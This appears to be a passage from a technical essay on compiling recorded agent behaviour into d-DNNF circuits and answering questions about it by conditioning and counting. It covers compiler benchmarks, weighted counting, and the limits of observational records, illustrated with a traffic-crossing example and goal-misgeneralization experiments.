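For some formulas, any d-DNNF a compiler produces must be exponentially large. Bova, Capelli and colleagues (2014), in *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas*, build such formulas from graphs by turning each point into a variable and each line between points x and y into a clause x ∨ y. They use expander graphs, in which each point has few lines but any set of up to half the points has many neighbours outside the set. Each clause has only two variables, and each variable can appear in as few as three clauses. Yet any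 DNNF for such a formula, deterministic or not, has a size of at least 2^Ω(n), where n is the number of variables.

The proof relies on decomposability. Every model uses some node in the graph that covers between a fixed fraction and half of the variables. In an expander, many lines connect the variables under that node with the variables outside it. Decomposability makes the choices inside and outside independent of each other. For each connecting line, the same end must be true in every model that uses the node, or some combination of choices would make both ends false and break the clause. This forces a fixed share of the variables to be true, which happens in only an exponentially small fraction of the formula's models. Because so few models use each such node, the graph needs exponentially many nodes.

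Darwiche and Marquis showed that some CNFs have no small DNNF under a widely believed assumption of complexity theory, and Bova and colleagues later proved it without any such assumption.

### A record is already a d-DNNF

None of these lower bounds is a problem for an agent's record, because a list of distinct full rows is already a d-DNNF. Any two rows differ in at least one variable, so they can't both be true, and no row mentions the same variable twice. *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (Vinall-Smeeth, 2024) also uses the fact that a DNF is a d-DNNF if at most one of its terms can be true at a time.

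With m distinct rows, n state variables and k actions, the list has m(n + k + 1) edges. For 10,000 rows, 30 state variables and two actions, it has 330,000 edges, which is small for a computer. If a compiler returns a larger d-DNNF or runs out of time, the user can keep the list.

The open encoding also has a d-DNNF of manageable size, even though it has far more models. We can build it from the same branching tree of recorded states as the CNF without helper variables. Wherever a branch matches no recorded state, it points to a single shared node that allows any one action. If no state has conflicting actions, the result has at most 6mn + k(k + 1) edges, or about 1.8 million in the same example. Darwiche and Marquis use a similar tree to prove that a list of models can be turned into a CNF or an OBDD in polynomial time.

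How much smaller a compiled graph can be depends on the data. There are far more possible records than small graphs, so most records have no very small d-DNNF. Even a simple policy doesn't guarantee a small graph. Suppose a controller lets cars go in every state, and the record holds 10,000 arbitrary states out of a billion. The policy fits in one line, but the observed-only formula also has to specify which 10,000 states were seen. The open formula likewise has to separate the states with a known action from the rest.

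Going through CNF can also lose the compression. The Tseitin version gives every row a helper variable, and each helper has to appear in the compiled graph. For the crossing with ten lamps, the graph has at least 6,144 leaves before clean-up, although a graph with 94 edges exists. Each helper's definition also includes all the other variables in its row, which prevents the compiler from detecting that the lamps are independent. Derkinderen's clean-up method removes the helpers, but it may not merge all the near-copies left behind. It seems sensible to build the tree directly from the rows first, merge identical branches, and keep a general compiler's output only if it is smaller.

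### Adding an observation

Suppose the observer finally sees an empty, dry crossing, and the controller lets cars go. We can add one AND to the OR at the root of the compiled graph:

¬c ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬r ∧ G ∧ ¬W

This takes six more edges, for a total of 29, and the formula now has seven models. The graph doesn't need recompiling. It is still deterministic because none of its old models has that state.

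The program should first check whether the state-action pair is already present, because adding it again would count it twice. If the state is present with a different action, the new row and each old row are still mutually exclusive, so the method works as before and the conflict remains visible.

Joining a new row to the graph with an OR works only because the row contradicts everything already there. Darwiche and Marquis show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can join two arbitrary d-DNNFs with an OR and return a d-DNNF. Each new row adds n + k + 1 edges with no compression, so after many additions it may be worth compiling again.

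New observations are harder to add in the open encoding. An unseen state already has one model for each possible action, so recording the observed action means removing the models for the others. If the graph has the tree form described above, the program can follow the new state's path until it diverges from every recorded state, then extend the graph from there. If the graph came from a general compiler, recompiling from scratch may be simpler.

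### How well do the compilers perform?

Adnan Darwiche and colleagues developed c2d, which was the standard compiler for years. It plans how to split the formula before the search begins. DSHARP, which appeared in 2012, looks for splits during the search instead. Christian Muise, its lead developer, later proposed the explanation method.

Muise and colleagues compared DSHARP and c2d on 300 problems from eight areas, including planning, graph colouring and hardware checking, with limits of 30 minutes and 1.5 GB of memory. DSHARP solved 286 and c2d solved 275. On average, DSHARP was about 27 times faster and its graphs were about five times smaller. The size difference was not statistically significant, and a few extreme cases strongly affected the average. On one set of planning problems, c2d's graphs averaged 36 times the size of DSHARP's, even though DSHARP produced the larger graph in 18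 of 26 cases.

In tests that turned DSHARP's components on and off, caching had the clearest effect on graph size. Lookahead and learning from contradictions reduced running time the most, but learning from contradictions also made the graphs larger on random problems. A user who wants a small graph for repeated questions may therefore need different settings from one who wants fast compilation.

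Jean-Marie Lagniez and Pierre Marquis introduced D4 in 2017. In 2025, Sundermann and colleagues chose it as their only Boolean baseline because it had substantially outperformed c2d and DSHARP in earlier tests on configurable software.

Their own compiler, p2d, reads inequalities directly. With ten minutes for translation and ten for compilation, it handled 98.4% of 2,700 artificial product models, compared with 42.6% for the route through CNF and D4. Most of that gap came from failures in translation to CNF, since D4 compiled nearly all the models that reached it. On 76 real models with only basic constraints, p2d handled 80.3% and D4 handled 81.6%, and p2d's graphs were somewhat larger (a median of 2,892 nodes against 2,310). Both routes failed on two industrial models with numerical constraints. Reading inequalities directly would rarely help with an agent that takes one action at a time,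 because that agent's record is already a list of Boolean rows.

The distributed compiler that Xu and colleagues published in July 2026, called dkc, divides a formula by fixing several variables in different ways. Each worker runs D4 on its own portion and keeps the resulting piece of graph in memory. The portions exclude one another, so a single OR can join the pieces, just as it joins a new observation to an old graph. They tested dkc on problems from the 2025 Model Counting Competition, with limits of 900 seconds and 32 GiB:

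| Compiler | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| D4 alone | 76 |
| dkc, 1 worker | 69 |
| dkc, 2 workers | 83 |
| dkc, 4 workers | 91 |
| dkc, 8 workers | 96 |
| dkc, 127 workers | 113 |

With 127 workers, dkc solved about 50% more problems than D4 alone, a useful but modest gain for so much hardware. The benefit was most consistent on problems that took D4 more than 100 seconds. On some problems dkc was slower, probably because dividing the formula in advance disrupted the variable order that had let D4 find a compact graph. In a second test, on 200 problems from applications that require compilation, D4 compiled 172 and dkc 181. Both took less than a second on 116 of them, so a cluster is unnecessary for many practical formulas.

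*d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026) extends compilation to formulas that contain arithmetic statements, such as "the distance is under 20 metres". The method first finds the logical links between these statements (a car within 10 metres is also within 20) and then compiles the result. Substantially more of the test problems compiled to d-DNNF than to OBDDs or a related form called SDDs, and in much less time. Finding the links took longer than the compilation.

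*On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) describes a compiler for rules that apply uniformly to many objects. The paper attributes part of its compiler's advantage over D4, c2d and Bella to fixing a whole block of related variables at each branch. A compiler for agents' records could try something similar with one-hot variables, branching once on the distance band instead of separately on near, middle and far.

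None of these benchmarks uses agents' records, so we can't infer from them how long a typical record takes to compile or how much it shrinks. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues call the representation in their traffic-light study "compact and structured", but they do not appear to report compile times or graph sizes. The most informative test would compare the number of edges in the compiled graph with the number in the plain list of distinct rows, for records of several sizes.

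## How do conditioning and counting answer a question?

Once the graph exists, a program can count its models in one pass from the leaves to the root. It can then answer most questions about an agent with two counts and a division.

### Counting

The program gives every leaf the value 1. At each AND it multiplies the values of the branches below, and at each OR it adds them. The value at the root is the number of models.

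Multiplying is correct because decomposability makes the branches under an AND independent, and adding is correct because determinism means that no model counts twice.

In the crossing with ten lamps, each lamp has two models (dark with the lamp on, and light with the lamp off), so the AND at the root multiplies the crossing's 6 models by 2 ten times, which gives 6,144. The program computes this total by visiting about a hundred edges, without listing the 6,144 rows.

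Each edge requires one addition or multiplication, so the running time is proportional to the size of the graph as long as the numbers stay small. They stay small in the observed-only encoding because no count can exceed the number of distinct rows. An open encoding with 80 yes-or-no sensors produces counts above 10²⁴. The program then needs exact arithmetic on large integers, since floating-point numbers would round away small groups of recorded states.

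### Why the graph has to be smooth

These rules undercount the models of the crossing's compiled graph, giving four although the record has six states. Each line below shows the value the rules produce, with an arrow to the correct value where the two differ.

```
OR                                     4 → 6
├─ AND: c                              3 → 4
│   └─ OR                              3 → 4
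│       ├─ AND: ¬p, G, ¬W              1 → 2
│       └─ AND: p                      2
│           └─ OR                      2
│               ├─ AND: r, W, ¬G       1
│               └─ AND: ¬r, G, ¬W      1
└─ AND: ¬c, p, W, ¬G                   1 → 2
```

Two of the branches don't mention r, so each adds only 1 to the total even though it covers both a wet state and a dry state. Smoothing fixes this by adding r ∨ ¬r to both branches. That expression is always true, so the formula keeps the same models, but its value is 2, which brings the total to 6. The two branches can share one copy of the expression, which takes the graph from 23 edges to 27.

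Skipping smoothing shrinks the counts by different factors, so it distorts the percentages too. The likelihood that people walk when a pedestrian is waiting comes out as 2/3 instead of 3/4. The likelihood that people walk without any condition comes out as 2/4, which happens to be right, so a programmer who tested only that question would miss the error.

A list of full rows is smooth because every row mentions every variable. The problem arises only when a compiler leaves out variables that make no difference within a branch.

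The standard repair adds the missing variables at each OR, one at a time. In the paper that introduced d-DNNF, Darwiche notes that this can multiply the size of the graph by up to the number of variables, but that the increase is small in practice. *Smoothing Structured Decomposable Circuits* (Shih, Beame and colleagues, 2019) gives a much faster method for structured graphs, in which every AND divides the variables according to one fixed tree. On an artificial graph of 8.5 million edges, built as a worst case, the standard method took 6,050 seconds and the new one about 4. A graph that branches on the variables in the same order along every path is structured, so the faster method would suit a tree built directly from an agent's record.

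We can also do plain counting without smoothing. If every leaf has the value 1/2, then r ∨ ¬r equals 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so leaving it out doesn't change the result. The crossing's root then has the value 3/16, and multiplying by 2⁵ for the five variables gives 6. Shih and colleagues mention a general technique of this kind, which can fail when it has to divide by zero.

### Conditioning and likelihood

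To condition the crossing's formula on a waiting pedestrian, the program replaces p with true and ¬p with false, then simplifies. The branch that contains ¬p becomes false and drops out. What remains is:

(c ∧ ((r ∧ W ∧ ¬G) ∨ (¬r ∧ G ∧ ¬W))) ∨ (¬c ∧ W ∧ ¬G ∧ (r ∨ ¬r))

This has 2 + 2 = 4 models, one for each recorded state with a pedestrian waiting. It is still a d-DNNF, because fixing a variable can't make two branches of an AND share a variable or make two mutually exclusive branches of an OR overlap.

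The simplified formula no longer contains p, so the program has to count over the four remaining variables. If it treats p as free, it gets 8, which is more than the whole record contains. A safer method gives the value 0 to every leaf that contradicts the condition, here just ¬p. Darwiche proves that the value at the root is then the number of models that meet the condition. This method leaves the graph unchanged, so the program can reuse the graph for the next question.

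The likelihood of x given a condition e is a ratio of two such counts, where Σ is the compiled formula:

likelihood of x given e = count(Σ | e ∧ x) / count(Σ | e)

Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues state this formula without e, but the software can apply it to a formula that it has already conditioned on e. On the crossing's observed-only formula, it gives:

| Question | Counts | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
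| How often do people walk? | 3/6 | 50% |
| How often do people walk when a pedestrian is waiting? | 3/4 | 75% |
| How often do people walk when a pedestrian is waiting in the rain? | 2/2 | 100% |
| How often is it raining when people walk? | 2/3 | 67% |

"How often" here refers to a share of distinct recorded states, not a share of time.

The last question is about the state given an action, while the others are about the action given a state. The same algorithm answers both kinds, because facts and actions are both variables in the formula. Asking about every fact in turn gives a profile of the states in which people walk: a pedestrian is waiting in 3 of 3, it is raining in 2 of 3, and a car is waiting in 1 of 3. This profile answers the question "what is the world like when the agent does X?" *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, 2020)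 uses the same ratio for classifiers, to measure how common a feature is among the inputs assigned to a given class.

If no recorded state meets the condition, as with a question about the empty crossing, the ratio is 0/0. The software should then answer "never observed", since 0% would suggest that the situation was observed and the action did not occur.

Conditioning only fixes individual variables, so "a car or a pedestrian is waiting" takes an extra step. The program can split this condition into two cases that exclude each other, c and ¬c ∧ p, and add their counts (4 + 2 = 6). Some conditions need far more cases, such as "an odd number of the 20 lanes are busy", which needs 524,288. If designers expect users to ask about such a condition, they can define a new variable for it before compilation, and users can then fix that variable like any other. The definition must make the variable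 true exactly when the condition holds, as in the full Tseitin transformation, or it could change the counts.

### Every likelihood at once

A useful display would show the likelihood of every fact and action, and update them all whenever the user changes the condition. A controller with 80 sensors and four actions has 84 variables, so counting separately for each one, plus once for the total, would take 85 passes through the graph. Darwiche showed how to compute all of these counts in two passes.

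The upward pass is the ordinary count, except that the program keeps the value of every node. The downward pass then gives each node a second number:

- The root gets 1.
- An OR passes its own number on to each branch.
- An AND passes on to each branch its own number multiplied by the upward values of the other branches.
- A node with several parents adds up the numbers from all of them.

The number at a leaf is the count of models that have that leaf true and meet the rest of the condition. Suppose the user has fixed p. The leaf W appears in two places in the crossing's smoothed graph. Under "car and pedestrian, raining", it gets 1. Under "no car", it gets 2, because the neighbouring r ∨ ¬r has the value 2. The total is 3, so people walk in 3 of the 4 states with a pedestrian waiting. The same two passes produce all of these numbers:

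| Leaf | Number | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| c | 2 | A car is waiting in 2 of 4 states |
| r | 2 | It is raining in 2 of 4 states |
| G | 1 | Cars go in 1 of 4 states |
| W | 3 | People walk in 3 of 4 states |
| ¬p | 2 | Switching the condition to "no pedestrian" would leave 2 states |

The leaf ¬p, in the last row, contradicts the condition, so its upward value is 0. Its downward number is the number of states that would match if the user reversed the condition. Adding this to the 4 for p gives 6, the number of states that would match if the user removed the condition. The software can therefore warn the user before a click that would leave no matching states.

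A node's downward number is a partial derivative. It measures how much the root's value would change if the node's value changed. *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) describes the downward pass as backpropagation, which also computes derivatives when training a neural network.

At an AND, the program can divide the total value by one branch's value to get the product of the others, but only if that branch's value is not 0. Every leaf that contradicts the condition has the value 0. Shih and colleagues' version for structured graphs skips smoothing and relies on division, so it requires every leaf to have a positive value. In their tests, it cut the number of arithmetic operations by 29% to 85%. For an agent's record, the program could make every leaf's value positive by simplifying the formula first, but it would then lose the information about reversing a condition.

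Darwiche notes that both passes have to run again whenever the condition changes. This should still be fast enough for a live display. The list of 10,000 rows from the previous section has 330,000 edges, and a program that handles ten million edges per second would finish both passes in less than a tenth of a second. Xu and colleagues timed batches of 1,000 queries, which mixed counting with other tasks, on compiled formulas from other applications. The average query often took less than a second, and the 500 queries in each batch that only checked whether any model existed typically took less than 0.1 seconds in total.

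A program could get the same likelihoods from an uncompressed list by tallying each column of the matching rows. The two-pass method saves time when the graph is much smaller than the list, and it also works on the open encoding, which has far too many models to tally. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues describe only the upward count, so their tool may compute each percentage separately.

### Yes-or-no questions, lists and samples

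Some useful questions don't need a percentage. A d-DNNF supports all of the following in polynomial time:

| Question | What the program does | Answer at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Do cars ever go when a pedestrian is waiting in the rain? | Condition on p, r and G, and check whether any model is left | No |
| Is a pedestrian always waiting when people walk? | Condition on W and ¬p, and check that no model is left | Yes |
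| In which states do people walk? | Condition on W and list the models | 010, 011 and 111 |
| What is a typical example of people walking? | Condition on W and draw a model at random | Any of the three, with equal probability |

The yes-or-no checks are the most robust of these because they need decomposability but not determinism. Without determinism, a model may be counted twice, but that can't change whether the count is zero. After the two passes, the software can read many of these answers directly from the leaves, since a leaf with the number 0 never occurs under the current condition. The search for minimal reasons behind an action also depends on a fast yes-or-no check of whether certain facts guarantee the action.

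The answers depend on the encoding. In the observed-only formula, a pedestrian is always waiting when the controller takes the walk action. In the open formula, the same check finds two models, one for each state of the empty crossing, so the answer becomes "no". This only means that the record doesn't rule out the walk action at an empty crossing, where nobody has observed the controller.

The program lists matching states by fixing one variable at a time and abandoning any choice that leaves no models. Audemard and colleagues show that the time between results is always polynomial, so a user can see the first few matches even if there are millions.

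The program can also find the kth match without listing the earlier ones. Suppose we want the third state in which people walk, with states sorted by c, then p, then r, and false before true. Two such states have no car waiting, so the third is the first one with a car. All the states with a car also have a pedestrian, so p is true. None of them is dry, so r is true. The answer is 111.

Xu and colleagues describe two ways to draw a random match. The program can pick a random number k and jump to the kth match, or it can walk down the graph and choose a branch at each OR with probability proportional to the branch's count. Walking down the graph is usually faster, but the result depends on the shape of the graph, so the same random seed may give different examples after recompilation. Jumping to the kth match is better if other people need to reproduce the examples.

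Changing the arithmetic lets the program answer other queries. Audemard and colleagues suggest comparing a class with a user's idea of a typical member by finding the member that differs from it in the most features. Suppose our typical state for walking is a pedestrian waiting alone in dry weather (010). Each leaf gets the value 1 if it differs from this state and 0 otherwise. The program adds the values at an AND and takes the largest at an OR, ignoring branches that contradict W. At the crossing, the answer is 2, from state 111, where a car is also waiting and it is raining. In a large record, a state that differs in many more features than expected would be a good place to start looking for faults.

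### Questions that stay hard

Darwiche and Marquis also list the operations that d-DNNF does not support efficiently, most of which involve combining or comparing formulas. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* still calls their map the standard reference. Several of the workarounds below are derived from the definitions and are not published results.

**Comparing two agents.** Suppose engineers retrain the crossing's controller and want to know whether the new version ever does something the old one did not. It never does exactly when the new formula entails the old one, meaning every model of the new formula is also a model of the old one. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can decide entailment for every pair of d-DNNFs.

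If the engineers still have the original records, the comparison is easy. For observed-only formulas, they can check whether each row of the new record appears in the old one. In the open encoding, the old formula is a list of clauses, and they can test each clause separately on the new graph. Darwiche and Marquis describe the same approach for checking a design against a specification. It also works for safety rules, such as "cars never go when a pedestrian is waiting in the rain", because each such rule is a single clause. The comparison is therefore hard mainly when only the compiled graphs are left.

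Darwiche and Marquis left open whether a polynomial-time method exists for testing if two d-DNNF formulas are equivalent, but they note that a fast randomised test does. The program gives each variable a random number, uses that number for the variable's leaf and one minus it for the negated leaf, and evaluates both graphs with the usual sums and products. Equivalent formulas always give the same result, and formulas that aren't equivalent almost never do if the program draws its numbers from a large enough range.

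This test can show whether a sensor matters. Rain is irrelevant to walking if people walk in the same states in wet and dry weather, apart from the rain itself. At the crossing these states differ, because people walk in the rain even when a car is also waiting. Comparing counts is not enough, because two different sets of states can have the same size. In the observed-only encoding, a gap in the record can also look like an effect of the sensor. For example, if nobody had seen a pedestrian waiting alone in dry weather, the two sets would differ there too.

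At the crossing, whenever people walk in dry weather, they also walk in the same situation when it rains, so rain can only change the decision in pedestrians' favour. Audemard and colleagues call this property monotonicity and check for it using entailment. A safety reviewer might want to check that the arrival of another pedestrian never makes a controller switch from letting people walk to letting cars go.

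Structured graphs can avoid the problem. Shih and colleagues note that a program can join two of them with an AND in polynomial time if they follow the same tree of variables. The "dry" and "wet" formulas come from the same graph, so they meet this condition. If the joined formula has as many models as the "dry" formula, every case that satisfies the "dry" formula also satisfies the "wet" one.

A user might ask in how many situations people walk, ignoring the rain. The answer is two (a pedestrian alone, or a pedestrian and a car), but counting the formula's states gives three. To get two, the program has to "forget" r, which means removing it while keeping everything the formula implies about the other variables. It can replace both r and ¬r with true, but branches that differed only in the rain may then overlap and be counted twice. The new formula is still decomposable, so the program can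 use it for yes-or-no questions but can't rely on it for counts. Darwiche and Marquis show that, unless P = NP, there is no polynomial-time way to forget even one variable and keep the formula in d-DNNF. If the user wants to keep only a few variables, the program can check each combination of their values for a match, which takes four checks for c and p and 1,024 for ten variables.

The negation of an observed-only formula would cover everything that isn't in the record. Darwiche and Marquis left open whether a program can negate a d-DNNF in polynomial time, and Vinall-Smeeth has since shown that it can't always do so for structured d-DNNF. If each recorded state has one action, a program can list the unseen states without the negation. It fixes the state variables one at a time and compares the number of models with the number of possible states. With a car waiting, the crossing has four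 possible states and four models, so nothing is missing. With no car but a pedestrian waiting, it has two of each. With neither, it has two possible states and no models, so the program lists 000 and 001 as unseen.

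## What do the percentages measure, and when do they mislead?

Plain counting treats all distinct recorded states alike, however often the agent met them. Suppose the observer at the crossing made 100 observations, spread over the six states like this:

| State (c, p, r) | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 | 010 | 011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | G | G | G | W | W | W |
| Visits | 40 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

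People walked in 25 of the 100 observations. The likelihood by counting is 50%, because people walk in three of the six states. Other questions show similar gaps:

| Question | Share of distinct states | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| How often do people walk? | 3/6 = 50% | 25/100 = 25% |
| How often do people walk when a pedestrian is waiting? | 3/4 = 75% | 25/50 = 50% |
| How often do people walk when a pedestrian is waiting in the rain? | 2/2 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% |
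| How often is it raining when people walk? | 2/3 = 67% | 10/25 = 40% |

Answers of 0% and 100% are the same in both columns, since they depend only on whether any recorded state breaks the pattern. An engineer looking for faults may prefer the share of states, because a rare state then counts as much as a common one. A pedestrian who wants to know how often people get to cross needs the share of visits.

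Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues describe a difference in likelihood between two light phases as a difference in "time". Their likelihoods come from unweighted counts, so this reading holds only if the controller visited its states about equally often. The number of visits also only approximates time in their simulation, because each choice holds the lights for 10 seconds, but a change of phase first adds 4 seconds of yellow.

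### Counting with weights

Weighted model counting can recover the share of visits. As Bryant (2025) explains in *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting*, each variable gets two weights, one for true and one for false. A model's weight is the product of the weights of its values, and a formula's weighted count is the sum of its models' weights. Plain counting is the case where every weight is 1.

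Weighted counting on a smooth d-DNNF uses the same pass as ordinary counting, except that each leaf starts with its own weight. *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas* (2013) applies this to logic programs with probabilities. One compiled graph then gives weighted counts under any evidence the user supplies.

Putting weights on the facts themselves, such as a low weight for rain because rain is rare, can't reproduce the table of visits. Dry observations outnumber rainy ones by 40 to 10, or four to one, when only a car is waiting, and by 15 to 5, or three to one, when only a pedestrian is waiting. A single pair of weights for rain would give the same ratio in both cases. As Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024) state explicitly in *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques*, such weights treat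 the variables as independent, and the formula then rules out some combinations.

The rows therefore need weights of their own. The method below follows from the definitions but is not a published one. The full Tseitin transformation already defines a helper variable for each row, which is true exactly when that row is. We can give t₁ a weight of 40, because the crossing's first row has 40 visits, and ¬t₁ a weight of 1. We weight the other helpers in the same way, using their own rows' visits, and every state and action variable keeps a weight of 1.

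Each model makes exactly one helper true, so its weight is the number of visits to that helper's row. The weighted count of the whole formula is 40 + 10 + 25 + 5 + 15 + 5 = 100. Conditioning on p leaves 50, and also conditioning on W leaves 25, so the correct share is 25/50 = 50%. The two-pass method from the previous section also works with these weights and gives the share of visits for every fact and action at once.

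The drawback is that the graph can share less. The clean-up that removes helper variables after compilation would also remove the weights, so at least one leaf per row has to stay. This rules out the compact graph for the crossing with ten lamps. Sharing is lost even in the original crossing, where two branches could use one copy of r ∨ ¬r when wet and dry counted equally, but now need separate copies with ratios of 4:1 and 3:1.

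A plain table with a column for visits gives the same answers by adding up the matching rows, so there is much less reason to compile the record if users mostly want shares of visits. Rows with the same number of visits could share one weight variable, and rows with a single visit need none. This would help with a large record in which most states occur once, but the two measures are also close in such a record.

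Values too large or too small to store are a lesser concern. Bryant tested 1,000 combinations of formulas and random weights with ordinary double-precision numbers, and 628 failed for this reason. But visit counts are whole numbers, and in the observed-only encoding their total can't exceed the number of observations.

### Policies that randomise

Suppose the crossing's controller really acts at random in state 111, and that people walked on four of the five visits to that state while cars went on the other. In the observed-only encoding, plain counting still gives each action 50%. With row weights of 4 and 1, the likelihoods are 80% and 20%. Weighted counting can therefore represent random policies, which Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues left to future work.

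We could also store the policy separately from the visit counts. State 111 would have weight 5, its number of visits, and two more variables would have the action probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 as their weights. *Exploiting Structure in Weighted Model Counting Approaches to Probabilistic Inference* (2014) describes this pattern for Bayesian networks, which are graphs of conditional probabilities. Some variables describe the state of the world and have weight 1, while others are there only to hold a probability.

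Separate weights let us ask about different conditions. For example, it was raining in 20 of the 100 observations at the crossing. To see what would happen if half of them were rainy, we can give r the weight 4 and leave the row weights unchanged. The total weight is then 160. With the original deterministic policy, the cases where people walk have a weight of 55, so people walk 34% of the time instead of 25%. This assumes that the controller's rule stays the same and that rain doesn't change how often cars and pedestrians arrive.

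Estimating a policy's action probabilities takes much more data if the policy randomises. When a policy is deterministic and the record includes all of its inputs, one visit to a state is enough to learn which action it takes there. But if a randomising policy chooses to walk on four of five visits, that record is compatible with a true probability of walking anywhere from about 28% to 99% (a 95% confidence interval, treating the visits as independent).

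If every state occurs only once in the record, the record can't show whether the agent acts randomly. A controller that tossed a coin in each of 10,000 different states would produce 10,000 rows with no conflicts. The absence of conflicts is therefore evidence of a deterministic policy only if the agent visited many states repeatedly.

### States the agent never reached

Weights can correct how much each recorded state counts, but they can't add information about states missing from the record. The missing states are rarely random, because the agent's actions help determine which states it meets. A traffic controller that clears queues quickly will seldom face a long one, so its record will contain little about how it handles long queues.

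*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) shows how misleading a record of observed behaviour can be. It uses six cases, with small trained agents in grid worlds, to argue that common questions about agents require experiments. In one case, two agents had learned to collect a reward in a square room. One had trained with rewards anywhere in the room, the other with rewards only in the southern quarter.

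When the reward was also in the south during testing, the first agent succeeded 98.8% of the time and the second 96.5%. The first agent still succeeded about 98.5% of the time wherever the researchers moved the reward, but the second succeeded only 71% of the time with the reward in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. A record of only the southern tests would have made the two agents look almost equally capable.

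### Hidden memory and missing variables

A policy can also depend on something the record leaves out. Suppose the crossing's controller normally lets cars go in state 110, but lets people walk once a pedestrian has waited through four turns. The record might then show 20 visits in which cars went and 5 in which people walked. Weighted counting would report an 80% likelihood that cars go, even though the controller doesn't choose at random and the likelihood is 0% once a pedestrian has waited through four turns.

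Adding a variable for "has waited through four turns" solves the problem, but the analyst has to think of it first. Lymperopoulos and Scheutz (2024), in *Oh, Now I See What You Want*, propose a way to find such variables automatically. Their example is a customer who buys strudel on some mornings and baklava on others, although both are always available. The customer sits down for coffee after buying strudel and leaves after buying baklava, but the choice looks random to anyone who hasn't noticed this.

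Their program groups situations in which the agent behaves similarly. If the agent does something very unlikely for a well-established group, the program creates a true-or-false variable to stand for a hidden internal state and uses it to split the group. Such a variable would fit easily into a logical formula. However, the program needs a record of what happened before and after each action, and the explanation method discards that order. The published tests are also only proofs of concept in simple grid worlds.

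Hidden memory doesn't always cause conflicts. In another of Déletang and colleagues' cases, an agent saw a cue at the start of a corridor and had to turn left or right at the far end. One agent had an internal memory and the other did not, yet both chose correctly at least 97% of the time. The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall halfway along. The agent with memory still chose correctly 99.6% of the time. The agent without memory chose correctly in 10.7% of trials with one cue and 0.4% with the other, because it had been using its position in the corridor to keep track of the cue. This weakness can't be detected from a record of undisturbed runs.

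### Variables that move together

If the crossing's record also included whether it was dark, and it happened to be dark exactly when it rained, every likelihood for rain would equal the corresponding likelihood for darkness. The record would be equally consistent with a controller that reacts to rain and one that reacts to darkness.

Déletang and colleagues built an experiment around this problem. Their agents had to collect a pill from the left or right end of a T-shaped maze, and the type of floor (grass or sand) always matched the pill's side. Agent A had trained only in mazes like this. Agent B had trained with every combination of floor and side. The researchers then changed the pill's side and the floor independently of each other, and estimated each agent's choices from 1,000 runs:

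| How often the agent | Agent A (two cases) | Agent B (two cases) |
|---|---|---|
| reaches the pill when floor and pill match | 99.6%, 98.7% | 99.6%, 99.6% |
| reaches the pill when its side is set independently | 53.6%, 47.3% | 99.6%, 99.6% |
| follows the floor when it is set independently | 99.6%, 98.7% | 51.5%, 49.7% |

Agent A had learned to follow the floor and ignored the pill. Conditioning on "pill on the left" in its original record would give an almost 100% likelihood that it goes left, and a user would naturally conclude that it was heading for the pill.

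The same thing happens in larger environments. CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin, normally at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained on the normal game kept running to the end of the level after the researchers moved the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated this result and tested a remedy, which was to place the training coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level. The agent then learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, so even modest variation can separate two explanations, in this case seeking the coin and running to the end.

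A compiled record can at least show when two recorded variables always change together. The software can check all four combinations of each pair and flag those with no models, which were never observed. For 30 variables, this takes 1,740 yes-or-no checks. In the example with darkness, it would flag "raining and light" and "dry and dark". This check is suggested here rather than taken from a source, and it can't detect a variable that is missing from the record.

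### Seeing and doing

Even when the record contains every variable that matters, conditioning on a variable doesn't show what would happen if someone changed it. In the 100 observations at the crossing, people walk in half of the cases where a pedestrian is waiting, but they wouldn't necessarily walk half the time if a pedestrian were always waiting.

All 50 observations without a pedestrian have a car. If we add a pedestrian to each, the 40 dry ones become state 110, where cars go, and the 10 rainy ones become 111, where people walk. People would then walk in 25 + 10 of the 100 cases, or 35%. The conditional figure is higher because the observations that already have a pedestrian include all those without a car.

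Causal researchers write the first quantity as P(W | p) and the second as P(W | do(p)), where "do" means setting a variable from outside. Calculating the second assumes that the controller uses only the three recorded facts and that extra pedestrians don't affect cars or rain. It also requires a recorded action for every altered state. If we remove the pedestrians instead, 20 observations become an empty crossing, which we never observed, so we can conclude only that people would walk between 0% and 20% of the time.

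*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives general bounds of this kind for AI systems, assuming that a set of cause-and-effect relationships can represent the system's view of the world.

In Déletang and colleagues' simplest example, two agents, one red and one blue, step left or right at the same moment. One leads and the other copies it, apart from occasional random moves. If the experimenter only watches, the probability that blue is the leader stays at 50%, however long the record. If the experimenter pushes red left and blue goes right, that probability rises to 82%.

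It is harder still to say what the agent would have done if things had been different, because the question concerns one past event. In a fifth case, an agent took a red pill after the right-hand gate opened, and the researchers asked what it would have taken if the left-hand gate had opened instead. They could not rerun the episode, so they relied on knowing that the agent either liked red pills or liked green ones. On that assumption, the probability that it would have chosen red again was 99.2%. They argue that nobody can make a meaningful claim of this kind without a comparable population of agents.

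### Can a record ever be enough?

Déletang and colleagues' conclusion that observation alone can answer none of their six questions seems too strong as a general rule. At the crossing, the controller takes different actions in states 110 and 111, which differ only in whether it is raining. If the record includes everything the controller uses, rain must have caused the difference.

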